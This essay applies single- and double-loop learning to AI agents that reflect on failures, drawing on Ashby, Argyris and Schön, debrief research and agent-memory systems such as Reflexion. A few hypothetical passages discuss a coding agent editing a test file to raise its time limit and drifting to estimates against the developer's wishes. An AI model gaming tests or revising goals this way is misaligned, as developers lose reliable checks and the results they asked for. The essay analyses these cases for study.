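# When self-critique changes an AI agent's behaviour: single-loop and double-loop learning

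## Single-loop and double-loop learning, and what each would mean for an AI agent

Single-loop and double-loop learning are terms from the study of organizations for two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, a person or an organization changes what it does but keeps its goals and standards. In double-loop learning, it also changes the goals and standards. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed the distinction in books published between 1974 and 1996, with companies and their managers in mind.

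The distinction also applies to AI agents, which are language models that act in steps, using tools and observing the results. Developers often have an agent assess what it has just produced or done, which is called self-critique. A critique that also explains a failure or states what to do next time is called a reflection. Some agents save their reflections and reread them before later attempts.

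For example, a developer asks a coding agent for a function that adds up each customer's orders from a file of two million rows, and the totals must be exact. A test stops the function after two seconds, before it has finished, so the test fails. The agent writes a reflection saying that the function went through the whole file once for every customer, and that it should instead go through the file once and keep a running total for each customer. It then rewrites the function that way, and the test passes.

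The second function is faster than the first, and there are several possible explanations. The agent may have fixed this one function but still be just as likely to write the slow version next time. It may now write differently whenever a file is large. It may now be pursuing a goal other than exact totals in under two seconds. Or the reflection may have had no effect, and the second attempt was better by luck, since a language model chooses its words partly at random. The text of the reflection could be the same in all four cases.

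### The thermostat and the second loop

Argyris and Schön's standard illustration of single-loop learning was a thermostat. *Chris Argyris*, an article on the education website infed, quotes the passage from their 1978 book, in which the thermostat receives information about the room's temperature and turns the heat on or off. The thermostat never changes its own setting. Argyris later described a double-loop thermostat, which would ask why it was set to 69°F and then explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically.

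The idea of a second loop is older. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to explain how a machine that obeys fixed laws could come to behave adaptively. He started from "essential variables", quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, such as the concentration of glucose in the blood. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows, so the liver, pancreas, kidneys and appetite all act to keep it in between. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits.

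A single feedback loop can do that only if its parts are properly connected. Ashby's example was an autopilot that keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. If the ailerons are connected in reverse, the autopilot keeps making every small roll larger. More correction makes things worse because the rule for correcting is wrong.

Ashby's remedy was a second feedback loop. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes the description from the 1960 edition. The first loop runs constantly between the machine and its surroundings. The second is much slower and acts only when certain variables leave their limits. It then keeps changing the parameters that determine how the machine reacts until the variables are back within their limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. In a lecture on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) connected this design to two kinds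 of disturbance that organisms face: frequent small ones, and occasional jumps in the conditions under which they operate.

The homeostat, an ultrastable machine built by Ashby, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent current to the others. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a stepping switch put new values into the connections. Ashby had taken these values from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together offered 390,625 combinations. In a demonstration with one unit, an operator reversed a connection by hand. The magnet swung out of bounds, the switch moved one step, and the magnet came back. After another reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. The machine tried values blindly, without diagnosing the fault, until the magnet was back within bounds.

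Argyris and Schön, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, the opening chapter of their 1996 book, credited Ashby with the distinction and compared double-loop learning to a change in a thermostat's setting. Ashby's term "parameter" is broader than a setting. It means any variable outside the system under study, and the ones that matter are those that affect the system's behaviour. A thermostat's dial and the wiring behind it are both parameters in this sense. The homeostat changes its wiring while its 45-degree limits stay fixed. When Ashby discussed a thermostat with a moving setting, the change came from outside and the temperature followed it.

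A machine can therefore have an effective second loop without ever revising a goal. An AI agent that rewrites its own methods after repeated failures would resemble the homeostat, but that alone would not show that it is a double-loop learner in Argyris and Schön's sense.

### What Argyris and Schön's definitions include

According to infed's summary of their 1974 book, Argyris and Schön described action in terms of governing variables, action strategies and consequences. Governing variables are whatever a person is trying to keep within an acceptable range, and action strategies are what the person does to keep them there. One action usually affects several governing variables, so people often have to trade one off against another. When the consequences are not what the person intended, they can either look for another strategy that serves the same governing variables or question the governing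 variables themselves.

The 1978 book applied this to organizations. Single-loop learning happens when an organization corrects an error in a way that lets it continue its present policies or reach its present objectives. Double-loop learning involves changing the underlying norms, policies and objectives.

*Organizational Learning II* (1996) contains the most exact version of the distinction. Argyris and Schön start from what they call a theory of action, which has the form "If you intend to produce consequence C in situation S, then do A." Such a theory also includes the values that make C seem desirable and the assumptions that give someone reason to expect A to produce C. Single-loop learning changes the strategies, or the assumptions underlying them, without changing the values. Double-loop learning changes the values of the theory-in-use (the rules people's behaviour actually follows,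 whatever they say about it) as well as the strategies and assumptions.

So adopting a new strategy is still single-loop learning if it serves the old values. In one of Argyris and Schön's examples, marketing managers notice that monthly sales are below expectations, look into the reasons and devise new strategies to bring sales back on target. However original the strategies are, this is single-loop learning, because the sales target has not changed.

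Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction. strategy+business, a management magazine, described single-loop learning as refining processes and double-loop learning as refining theories and assumptions about how the world works. The infed article suggests that in single-loop learning people largely take even their strategies for granted. The academic literature is not much clearer. *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Auqui and Furlan, 2023) reviewed 128 studies to clear up the confusion, but its own definition of governing variables includes beliefs and assumptions, which in the 1996 text can change within a single loop. Argyris and Schön are partly responsible, since their 1978 wording listed policies with norms and objectives.

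The 1996 definition reserves the term "double-loop learning" for changes in what counts as success. This restriction matters for AI agents because their reflections on failed attempts often mention a mistaken assumption, such as that the file was small, that a library function existed, or that the input was sorted. If dropping such an assumption counted as double-loop learning, much ordinary debugging would qualify, and the term would no longer describe anything unusual.

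Argyris and Schön set another condition for both kinds of learning. An insight counts as organizational learning only if behaviour changes with it and the organization retains it, in its members' picture of how things work or in files, charts and written procedures. Of the 24 conceptual studies in Auqui and Furlan's review, only 14 defined double-loop learning as a change in both thinking and behaviour. Eight defined it as a change in thinking only, and two as a change in behaviour only. Auqui and Furlan regard the last two definitions as departures from the original idea. By the original standard, an agent's written statement that it now has different priorities is not enough to count as double-loop learning.

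Double-loop learning is not always an improvement. Argyris and Schön wrote that the new values may turn out to be undesirable, and that only a critique of the particular change can show whether they are.

Argyris and Schön's longest example in the chapter concerns a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. The division developed new technologies, but some were suited to consumer products, which the firm had never made. Exploiting them would have meant new marketing, shorter product cycles and constant change. The managers also wanted a predictable business, and making the division more efficient only sharpened the conflict between the two aims. In Argyris and Schön's analysis, nobody learns anything if one faction overpowers the other, or if both give up and compromise. If the managers find research projects that produce growth within the existing business, they have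 found a "single-loop solution" to what looked like a double-loop problem. If they weigh growth against predictability, or ask why they hold those standards, they may change the standards, which would be double-loop learning.

### The parts of an agent

To apply this to software, we need to know where in an agent a change could take place. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) described an agent's main parts in terms that borrow from older research on human and machine memory.

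The language model is at the centre of an AI agent. Its weights, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine how it continues a piece of text. The model is stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anything it should take into account, including what it wrote a minute ago, has to be in the context, the text it receives for that call.

The scaffold is the program around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that runs them. It assembles the context, reads the model's output, carries out the action (running a test, say) and puts the result into the next context. This loop also makes reflection possible. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, argued that common neural network designs had feedback loops but no reflective loop, meaning no level at which the system examined its own workings. A scaffold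 can supply something like a reflective loop by giving the model its own earlier output to read.

Memory is what the scaffold saves for later use. Sumers and colleagues distinguish episodic memory, which holds records of past attempts, from semantic memory, which holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself. A lesson, meaning a general statement drawn from past attempts, belongs in semantic memory. A third kind, procedural memory, is knowledge of how to do things, held implicitly in the model's weights and explicitly in the scaffold's code. They define learning as writing to any of these long-term stores. They considered changes to procedural memory much riskier than changes to the other two, since new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

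The evaluator is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the slow function it is the test, but in other cases it may be a person, a scoring program or the model itself. Outside evidence is information about success that the model did not generate, such as a test result but not the model's opinion of its own function.

### Three levels of change

These parts together produce the agent's policy, the mapping from situations to actions. In symbols:

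`action = π(situation; weights, scaffold, memory, goal)`

The situation, before the semicolon, is everything specific to the current attempt, such as the file, the code so far and the latest error message. The terms after the semicolon are what the agent brings to every attempt. The context has no term of its own because the scaffold assembles it from the others. Because the model's output is partly random, π strictly speaking gives a probability for each possible action, and two runs with identical terms can end differently.

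The formula is close to Argyris and Schön's theory of action, which has a situation S, an intended consequence C and an action A. C corresponds to the goal. The assumptions that link A to C are spread across the agent's weights, scaffold and memory.

A patch changes one action or answer without changing later behaviour. A strategy revision is a lasting change in how the agent pursues a goal it keeps, and a goal revision is a lasting change in what it pursues or counts as success. Both are policy revisions.

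| Change | What differs | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The situation, for the current attempt | Single-loop |
| Strategy revision | Weights, scaffold or memory | Single-loop |
| Goal revision | Goal, often with other terms too | Double-loop |

Suppose first that the coding agent has only patched its function. During the second attempt, the reflection was in the context with the failed code and the test result. The same policy gave a different action because the reflection had changed the situation. When the task ended, the scaffold discarded the context. If another developer asks for stock totals by warehouse the next day, the agent is as likely to read the whole file once per warehouse as it was before the reflection. Argyris and Schön describe something similar in small firms, where only a few people have the new understanding and it disappears when they leave.

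The 1978 thermostat is in the same position. It turns on the heat when the room is cold, but its rule for doing so does not change. Under the 1996 definition, which requires some change in strategies or assumptions, that would hardly count as learning. In common use, then, "single-loop" covers both a momentary correction and a lasting change of method. That distinction is at least as important as the one between single-loop and double-loop learning for anyone who wants to know whether self-critique helps an agent.

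Now suppose the scaffold saves a lesson that the agent should work out how running time grows with the number of rows before it writes code that reads a file. The next day's context includes this lesson, and the agent writes the warehouse function with a single pass through the file. The change in the memory term has changed the agent's behaviour. The same revision could have been made in the scaffold, by adding a step that times every new function on a large file, or in the weights, by further training on attempts that passed. In each case the agent still aims at exact totals within the time limit, so this is a strategy revision and therefore single-loop learning.

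Saving the lesson changes the agent's memory but may not change its policy in practice. The scaffold may never retrieve the text, or the model may read it and write the slow loop anyway. A lasting change can also rest on a mistake. Perhaps the first function failed because the test machine was busy, and the second would have failed too at that moment. The agent would then have revised its strategy for no good reason. Argyris and Schön use the term "superstitious learning", borrowed from the organization theorist James March, for lessons that take one event to be the cause of another because it came first.

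For an example of goal revision, suppose instead that no obvious exact method finishes within two seconds. The developer's requirements of exactness and speed now conflict, as growth and predictability did in the chemical firm. The agent might still find a way to meet both, perhaps by building an index of the file beforehand, and that would be a single-loop solution. Or it might return an estimate from a sample of the rows. If it does so once, as a stopgap, it has patched its answer. If from then on it treats a good estimate as success whenever an exact answer would be slow, it has given exactness less weight and so revised its goal, quite possibly against the developer's wishes.

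The agent could also ask what the time limit is for. If the developer replies that the totals go into a nightly report that nobody is waiting for, the limit can be removed, and later tasks of this kind can start from a different standard. This outcome is closest to what Argyris and Schön hoped for from managers, because an inquiry into the standard led to the change.

The agent could instead open the test file and raise the limit to ten seconds. How to classify this edit depends on the agent's original goal. If the goal was exact totals in under two seconds, the agent has given up part of it. If the goal was only to make the test pass, editing the test is a new strategy for the same goal, and no second loop is involved. The edit looks the same in both cases, so we would need to see how the agent behaves in other situations to tell them apart.

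### Where the analogy is loose

Much of Argyris and Schön's work concerns how managers avoid embarrassment and threat, and how this keeps them from questioning their own standards. An AI agent has no career to protect and no colleagues to be embarrassed in front of. If it fails to revise a goal, there are more mundane explanations to consider first, such as a scaffold that discards the agent's reflection or a goal the agent cannot edit.

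It is also harder to say where an agent's goal is. The formula has a separate term for the goal, but different parts of the system can fill that role. The goal may be a sentence in the prompt, a tendency that training has left in the weights and that is not written down anywhere, or a standard implicit in the scoring program that decides which attempts the agent keeps and learns from. These can conflict. If the prompt specifies exact totals but the scoring program measures only speed, an agent that saves whatever scores well could drift towards fast estimates while the prompt stays the same.

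Another thermostat, from early AI research, shows how easily goal and strategy can be mixed together. Sumers and colleagues reproduce its four rules, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns it on. If the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on, it turns the furnace off. Between 70 and 72, it stops. Below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. The desired temperature appears only as the numbers 70 and 72 in the rules' conditions. Changing those numbers revises the goal and swapping the furnace for the heater revises the strategy, but both are edits to the same four rules. Much of what a modern agent stores in prompts and written instructions mixes goal and strategy in this way.

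Goals are also nested. Argyris's double-loop thermostat questions whether it should be set to 69°F, but it never questions the larger goal of heating the room economically. Relative to that larger goal, it has only found a better strategy. Argyris and Schön acknowledged that some norms are peripheral and local while others are fundamental to the whole organization, and that this complicates their distinction. The two-second limit is ambiguous in the same way, because it is both a standard for the function and a means of keeping some larger program responsive. Whether dropping it counts as revising a goal depends on which goal is treated as fixed, and an experimenter has to decide that before looking at the results.

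Whether a change counts as double-loop learning also depends on who is counted as part of the system. Developers often rewrite an agent's prompt after reading its account of its failures, and from then on the agent pursues a different goal. If the system includes the developer, it has detected an error and changed its standards in response, which is double-loop learning. If the system is only the agent, someone outside it has changed its goal, just as someone outside Ashby's thermostat moved the setting and the temperature followed.

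## Why people and organizations reflect without changing

For 15 years Chris Argyris studied management consultants, whose job is to teach others to do things differently, and he expected them to be good at learning. He reported in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) that they welcomed changes to pay schemes, job designs and leadership training, but progress stalled once the subject was their own performance. They sincerely wanted to improve, and they could talk about a failed project for hours.

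### A meeting about a disappointing project

At one leading consulting company, the manager of a project team called a meeting to review a recent job. The client was largely satisfied, but the manager and some of the team thought they had delivered less than they could have. To make an honest discussion possible, the manager invited an outside consultant whom the team trusted and told the team that no subject was off limits, including his own conduct. He agreed to a recording of the whole meeting so that anyone could later check who had said what.

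The team members criticized only other people. They said the clients had been arrogant and uncooperative, and their own managers had been unavailable and badly prepared. The manager accepted several of the complaints about himself. He agreed that his way of asking questions had closed down discussion, and that he should have refused when his superior wanted the report too soon. After about three hours, he asked what errors the team members might have made. They went back to criticizing the clients and the managers, and their best suggestion was to "promise less" next time.

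The team members had not raised these complaints during the project because they did not want to alienate the client or sound like whiners. When someone pointed out that they had no evidence that the clients were unwilling to learn, they repeated the charge more forcefully. Argyris allowed that the complaints might be true, but objected that nobody tested them and that they left the team with nothing to do differently.

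Promising less would have lowered the team's standard of success. People can evidently change a standard without examining their own part in a failure, which is one reason to ask how they came to revise a goal as well as whether they did.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Argyris and Schön explained such meetings by distinguishing two theories of action. A person's espoused theory is how they say they act. Their theory-in-use is the set of rules they actually follow, which an observer has to infer from their behaviour. The team members espoused continuous improvement, but they acted on a different rule, which was roughly to explain a disappointing result by what others did and avoid testing the explanation. People are usually unaware of this difference, so the team members were not lying. Someone who reflects sincerely may therefore revise their espoused theory and leave their theory-in-use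 unchanged.

Argyris thought most theories-in-use rest on the same four values: to stay in unilateral control, to win rather than lose, to suppress negative feelings, and to be as rational as possible, meaning to set clear objectives and judge oneself by them. Argyris and Schön called this pattern Model I (infed, *Chris Argyris*). Argyris thought its purpose was to avoid embarrassment, threat and feelings of incompetence.

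Under Model I, someone who reaches a conclusion about why things went wrong keeps the reasoning private, since stating it openly could upset people or expose a mistake. This blocks learning because nobody else can correct the reasoning. If a colleague challenges the conclusion anyway, the person treats the challenge as a new threat and responds in the same way. The case team did this when it blamed its silence during the project on the clients' sensitivity.

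In an organization, these habits become defensive routines, shared ways of avoiding embarrassment that also keep people from finding what causes the embarrassment. Argyris and Schön's examples include scapegoating, mixed messages and taboos on discussing certain problems. One chief executive in Argyris's article urged his four department heads to think of the organization as a whole, while calling for budget cuts that set them against each other. He also pretended that they all agreed about the problem, and in response they tried to work out what he really wanted.

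Better motivation and procedures do not necessarily help. Another consulting company set up a new performance evaluation system. The consultants helped design it and generally liked it, until managers rated six of their colleagues below standard and eventually dismissed them. At two long meetings, consultants called the evaluations biased and the criteria vague. The chief executive answered each charge and asked for evidence to the contrary. The consultants insisted that a fair system must rest on documented data, but they could give no first-hand examples of unfairness in the six cases.

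Argyris and Schön's alternative, Model II, has different governing variables: valid information, free and informed choice, and commitment to the choice made. People who follow it state their reasoning, illustrate it with examples others can check, and invite others to find errors in it. Moving from Model I to Model II is double-loop learning because it changes the governing variables.

Argyris used a written exercise to start this change. The chief executive described a meeting he planned to hold with his four department heads. On the right-hand side of a page he wrote what he would say and how they would probably answer. On the left he wrote what he would think but keep to himself. He then went through the page with the department heads instead of holding the meeting. Many of his unspoken assumptions about them turned out to be wrong, and they had noticed much of what he thought he was hiding.

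The first consulting company later trained its staff in this kind of reasoning. Argyris wrote an imagined version of the case-team meeting, based on sessions he had attended with other teams after the training. When the consultants call the clients arrogant, the manager asks what the clients said and did. One client had asked a consultant whether he had ever met a payroll, and others had asked how old the consultants were or how long they had been out of school. The group now has a problem it can act on, and it discusses how to answer a client who doubts that such young people can help.

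### Learning the wrong thing from experience

People can also fail to learn without being defensive. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) treats learning as the process of turning conclusions about an organization's past into routines that guide its behaviour. These routines include rules, procedures and strategies, as well as beliefs. An organization can follow this process honestly and still end up with bad routines.

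Superstitious learning is one way this happens. People credit an outcome to the wrong cause but feel convinced that they have learned something. The risk is greatest when the outcome depends very little on what anyone did. An organization commits to whichever routines it tried first when times are so good that almost any routine succeeds, and keeps changing routines in search of one that works when times are so bad that every routine fails.

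Targets can have the same effect. If an organization keeps resetting its target close to its current performance, it will land above or below the target almost by chance. If every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some will stay above it and others below. In either case, meeting or missing the target gives the organization little information about its methods.

People also interpret results to fit what they already believe. Levitt and March noted that leaders tend to attribute successes to their own actions and failures to other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. When a policy fails, its advocates tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. An organization can revise its day-to-day routines many times without changing these beliefs, because the beliefs can accommodate almost any result.

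A competency trap arises when an organization gets good results with an inferior procedure. The organization is learning which procedure to use while also getting better at the one it is using. The good results lead it to practise the inferior procedure more, so it never gains enough experience with a superior one to make switching worthwhile. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples.

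The learning curve that they reproduce from studies of aircraft production makes it possible to work out how strong the trap can be:

`C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a)`

Here C(n) is the labour cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant that sets how fast the cost falls. In an invented example, every doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fifth. A factory's old method cost 100 for the first unit and, after six doublings, costs about 26 for the 64th. A new method costs 60 for its first unit and improves at the same rate. It is 40 per cent cheaper than the old method at equal experience, but its cost does not fall below 26 until the 14th unit. A manager who reviews a trial of five units will correctly find that the new method costs more than the old one does now, and will probably drop it.

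Levitt and March added that the trap is less likely to hold if the new procedure is much better than the old one, or if people learn it fast. But learning quickly which procedure to choose makes the trap worse, because the organization settles on one before it has tried the others properly. Frequent small changes can also lead to random drift instead of improvement, because each change alters the situation before anyone has understood the effect of the last one.

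### What debriefs improve

The best quantitative evidence that reflection helps people comes from after-action reviews, also called debriefs. The military developed them, and hospitals now use them widely. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes the usual format. After an exercise or a real event, the participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could do better.

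*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average improvement was d = 0.79, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person who had a review above nearly four in five of those who did not. A 2013 meta-analysis had estimated the effect on task performance at 0.67, or about 25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.54 without three outlying studies, and it was much higher for subjective ratings (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58).

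In Keiser and Arthur's analysis, reviews were consistently more effective when they were matched to the individual or the team, and when they used an objective record of the performance, such as a video. The finding about records is less certain, because the 2013 analysis found almost no difference between reviews with and without recordings or similar aids. Other features mattered only in combination. Reviews that participants led themselves worked best for teams, or when an objective record was available. More structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. According to QIC-WD, individuals did better when an expert led the review, and they then needed a record less.

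These results are good evidence for structured discussion of a specific event, but weaker evidence for reflection alone. The 2013 analysis excluded private diaries and counted a debrief only if it drew on several team members or on at least one source besides the learner, such as an observer or a video. Such debriefs usually give the learner new information, and the average effect cannot show how much of the benefit comes from that information and how much from thinking about it.

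It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues trained students to escape from a burning office building in a computer simulation. Between practice sessions, a randomly assigned group did ten-minute reviews and the rest did unrelated reading. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students came back and tried to escape from a burning hotel. The students who had done reviews had lost more of their skill and regained it faster, but neither difference was large or statistically significant. In one of the few earlier studies that Muñoz and colleagues found, anaesthetists who had done a single review scored 3.5 per cent higher six to nine months later, while a control group's scores stayed the same.

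Reviews do not always help in the short term. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a student thesis, followed discussion groups in psychology courses for a semester and found no overall improvement in performance, though its author did not consider the result conclusive.

None of this is evidence of double-loop learning. The studies measured attitudes, knowledge, teamwork and task performance, mostly in training, where the instructors had already decided what counted as good performance. In the fire simulation, a student earned up to 800 points for getting out quickly and 10 for each door closed to slow the fire. A student who decided that protecting other people mattered more than a fast escape, and stopped to close every door, would probably have scored worse. Researchers can use a fixed score to detect a better strategy, but not to tell a revised goal from a decline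 in skill.

### Criticisms of Argyris and Schön

In the 2013 analysis of debrief studies, 17 of the 46 samples had a separate control group, while the other 29 compared people or teams only with themselves. Argyris's 1991 article draws on cases that he observed or helped to bring about, and it does not compare the trained teams with untrained ones. The company may have changed for other reasons, or people may have learned to speak in the way he approved of. The second possibility is awkward for the theory, since fluent talk about openness could be a new espoused theory.

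Argyris and Schön intervened in organizations because they thought that researchers who only observe defensive behaviour tend to mistake it for a permanent feature, and that the way to find out whether it is permanent is to try to change it. This is a good argument for intervening, but a comparison group is still needed.

Argyris's theory also risks circular reasoning. He used the meetings about the six dismissals to infer rules that would explain the consultants' behaviour. One rule was that, when someone asks for examples, you should leave out any data that would let others judge for themselves. The consultants found these rules abhorrent, and Argyris wrote that when they denied the rules, they almost always confirmed them. If agreement and denial both support the theory, only the consultants' behaviour can count against it. For example, a consultant who answered the chief executive with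 a documented case of unfair treatment would have broken the rule about examples. The theory is testable as long as the observer writes down the inferred rules before the meeting used to test them.

Measurement is a harder problem, because the researchers whose work Auqui and Furlan reviewed disagreed about whether double-loop learning has to include a change in behaviour. Argyris and Schön conceded that their category of organizational learning had unclear boundaries, but argued that it was still usable if many cases clearly belonged to it and if one knew what information would settle the rest. For double-loop learning, that information would have to include how people behave when the old and new standards require different actions, which a questionnaire about openness to change cannot show.

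The term "triple-loop learning" has added to the confusion. Tosey, Visser and Saunders (2012) found that writers use it in three ways: for a level above double-loop learning, for learning how to learn, and for the third level in the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's hierarchy. Argyris and Schön did not use the term in their published work, although they discussed learning how to learn. Ranking learning how to learn above double-loop learning is misleading, because a team that starts keeping better project records may learn faster without changing any of its goals.

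### Predictions for any system that reflects

This research suggests several predictions about anything that examines its own behaviour, whether it is a person, a company or a program.

If Argyris and Schön are right, the rules an observer infers from a system's past behaviour will predict what it does next better than the system's own account of its rules. An experimenter can write down both sets of rules, put the system in a new situation and see which set predicts better. If they do equally well, the system has no important gap between its espoused theory and its theory-in-use.

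Argyris attributed the gap between reflection and change to embarrassment and threat, so the gap should be smaller where admitting a fault brings neither. If a system with no reputation to protect shows just as large a gap, embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation.

Reflection should change later behaviour more when the system has a record of what happened, or someone else's observations, than when it has only its own recollections and opinions. This prediction is wrong if equally long reflection without such records or observations changes behaviour just as much and for just as long.

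Levitt and March's account of superstitious learning implies that a system will draw confident lessons even from noise. To test this, an experimenter could decide success and failure by a coin toss, without telling the system, and then read the lessons it records. A system that records no lessons, or expresses less confidence in them than in lessons from real results, judges evidence better than the organizations Levitt and March described.

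Competency traps should become stronger with practice. If two systems are offered the same better method, the one with more experience of the old method should take longer to switch. Requiring both to use the new method long enough to become skilled at it should remove most of the difference. If prior practice has no effect on switching, something other than a competency trap is keeping the old method in use.

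Finally, a system that cannot meet all its standards at once is likely to try new strategies rather than change its standards, unless someone specifically questions them. This can be tested by giving two groups the same impossible combination of requirements, asking only one group what the requirements are for, and comparing which standards each group applies in later tasks. If both groups revise their standards equally often, reflection extends to standards more easily than Argyris and Schön believed.

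## The view that written reflection is a form of learning

Argyris and Schön's account of learning requires both retention and changed behaviour. An AI agent can easily meet the retention condition, because its scaffold can save a reflection and supply it again before later attempts. Many researchers who build such agents regard this as learning in the full sense, although the model's weights do not change.

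### Why changing the memory changes the policy

Because a language model is stateless, anything that changes its context can change its behaviour, just as a change to the weights can. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) accordingly defines an agent's policy to include both its memory and the parameters of its language model. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), takes a similar position. It defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold, and notes that the harness may adapt the agent's policy in response to feedback.

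*MemRL* (2026) and *Memento-Skills* (2026) express the idea in the same formula:

`π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(m | s, M) × p(a | s, m)`

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s when its memory is M. The sum runs over the items m in M. The term μ is the probability that the scaffold retrieves item m. The term p is the probability that the model takes action a after reading m, and it is the only one of the two that depends on the model's weights.

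Suppose the coding agent, with no relevant memories, writes the fast, single-pass function 30 per cent of the time. The scaffold then saves a lesson about running time. If it retrieves the lesson nine times out of ten, and the model writes the fast version 80 per cent of the time after reading it, the probability of getting the fast version rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. This is a large change in the agent's policy, made without changing the model's weights.

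If the scaffold never retrieves a lesson, or the model doesn't use it, the probability stays at 0.30. Only experiments on stored lessons can show how often this happens.

*Memento-Skills* adds a theorem from the same team's earlier work: under certain conditions, a system that keeps reading from and writing to its memory converges on the best retrieval policy. The theorem covers how the system chooses among stored items and doesn't guarantee that the items are correct.

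*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes the change differently. It compares a GPT-4.1 agent with and without guidelines extracted from its earlier attempts. The agent completed more tasks with the guidelines, but the paper attributes the gain to a separate memory layer and "not to a change in the agent itself". The disagreement is about what counts as part of the agent, which the experiment cannot settle. The agent has learned if it includes the memory, as the definition of policy in the first section does, but not if it is only the model and its reasoning loop.

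The separation means that anyone who deletes the guidelines gets the old behaviour back. Supporters of written lessons see this as an advantage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Context Engineering* that people can read a context and remove an entry that is wrong or that the law requires them to delete, usually more cheaply than they could retrain a model.

### How Reflexion works

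Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion method has an actor, an evaluator, a self-reflection model and a memory. The actor is a language model that chooses actions based on the situation and the memory. When the attempt ends, the evaluator scores it. The self-reflection model then uses the attempt, the score and the existing memory to write down what went wrong and what to do instead. The scaffold adds this text to the memory and starts the same task again. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections, because models in 2023 could not process long contexts.

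In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, which also had a lamp. It took the mug to desk 2 and twice tried to use a lamp that was not there. After failing the task, the agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

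The advice about the order seems to have made no difference, since the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. The part that helped was probably the lamp's location, which applies only to that room.

An agent based on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials. Its evaluator was a simple rule that ended a trial when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. A comparison agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials, so more attempts alone do not explain the result.

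The evaluator's contribution is clearest in an experiment on 50 difficult programming problems in the language Rust. GPT-4 wrote its own tests for each problem, and a compiler ran them. Shinn and colleagues then removed the tests, the written reflections or both:

| | Without written reflection | With written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% solved | 52% solved |
| With tests | 60% solved | 68% solved |

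Reflection helped only when the agent also had test results, and without them it made the agent worse. According to Shinn and colleagues, an agent without tests could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. The test results showed the agent when to stop and gave it an actual error to explain in its reflection. Eight percentage points is only four problems here, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

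A poor evaluator can cancel the benefit of written reflection. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 per cent. On another set, MBPP, it lowered the score from 80 to 77. About 16 per cent of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. The agent submitted these faulty programs without reflecting further.

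Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method struggles on tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses neither the trials nor the memory. A model writes an answer, criticizes it against a stated requirement, such as a more positive tone, and rewrites it. The criticism can improve the answer, but nothing carries over to the next task. The method can also lower a newer model's performance. In *ACCORD* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 63.7 per cent of the standard test tasks in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. With Self-Refine it completed 60.1 per cent.

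### From notes on one task to lessons for many

A note that the lamp is on desk 1 is useless in another house, but later systems store material that could help with many tasks. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of working code. ExpeL (2023) extracts general rules from past attempts. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) has a model keep notes for itself as it works through a series of problems. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects strategies from successes and failures, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues' Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) builds up a long playbook.

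| System | What it stores | When the model uses it | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Recent reflections on one task | On the next trial of that task | A score for each trial |
| Voyager | Functions in code | When a later task needs the skill | The result of running the code in the game |
| ExpeL | General rules and past attempts | On new tasks, after retrieval | Whether past attempts succeeded |
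| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and pieces of code | On each new problem | None beyond the model's own judgement |
| ReasoningBank | Short strategies with titles | On tasks similar to earlier ones | A model's verdict on each attempt |
| ACE | A playbook of short entries | On every task, usually in full | Test results, error messages or correct answers |

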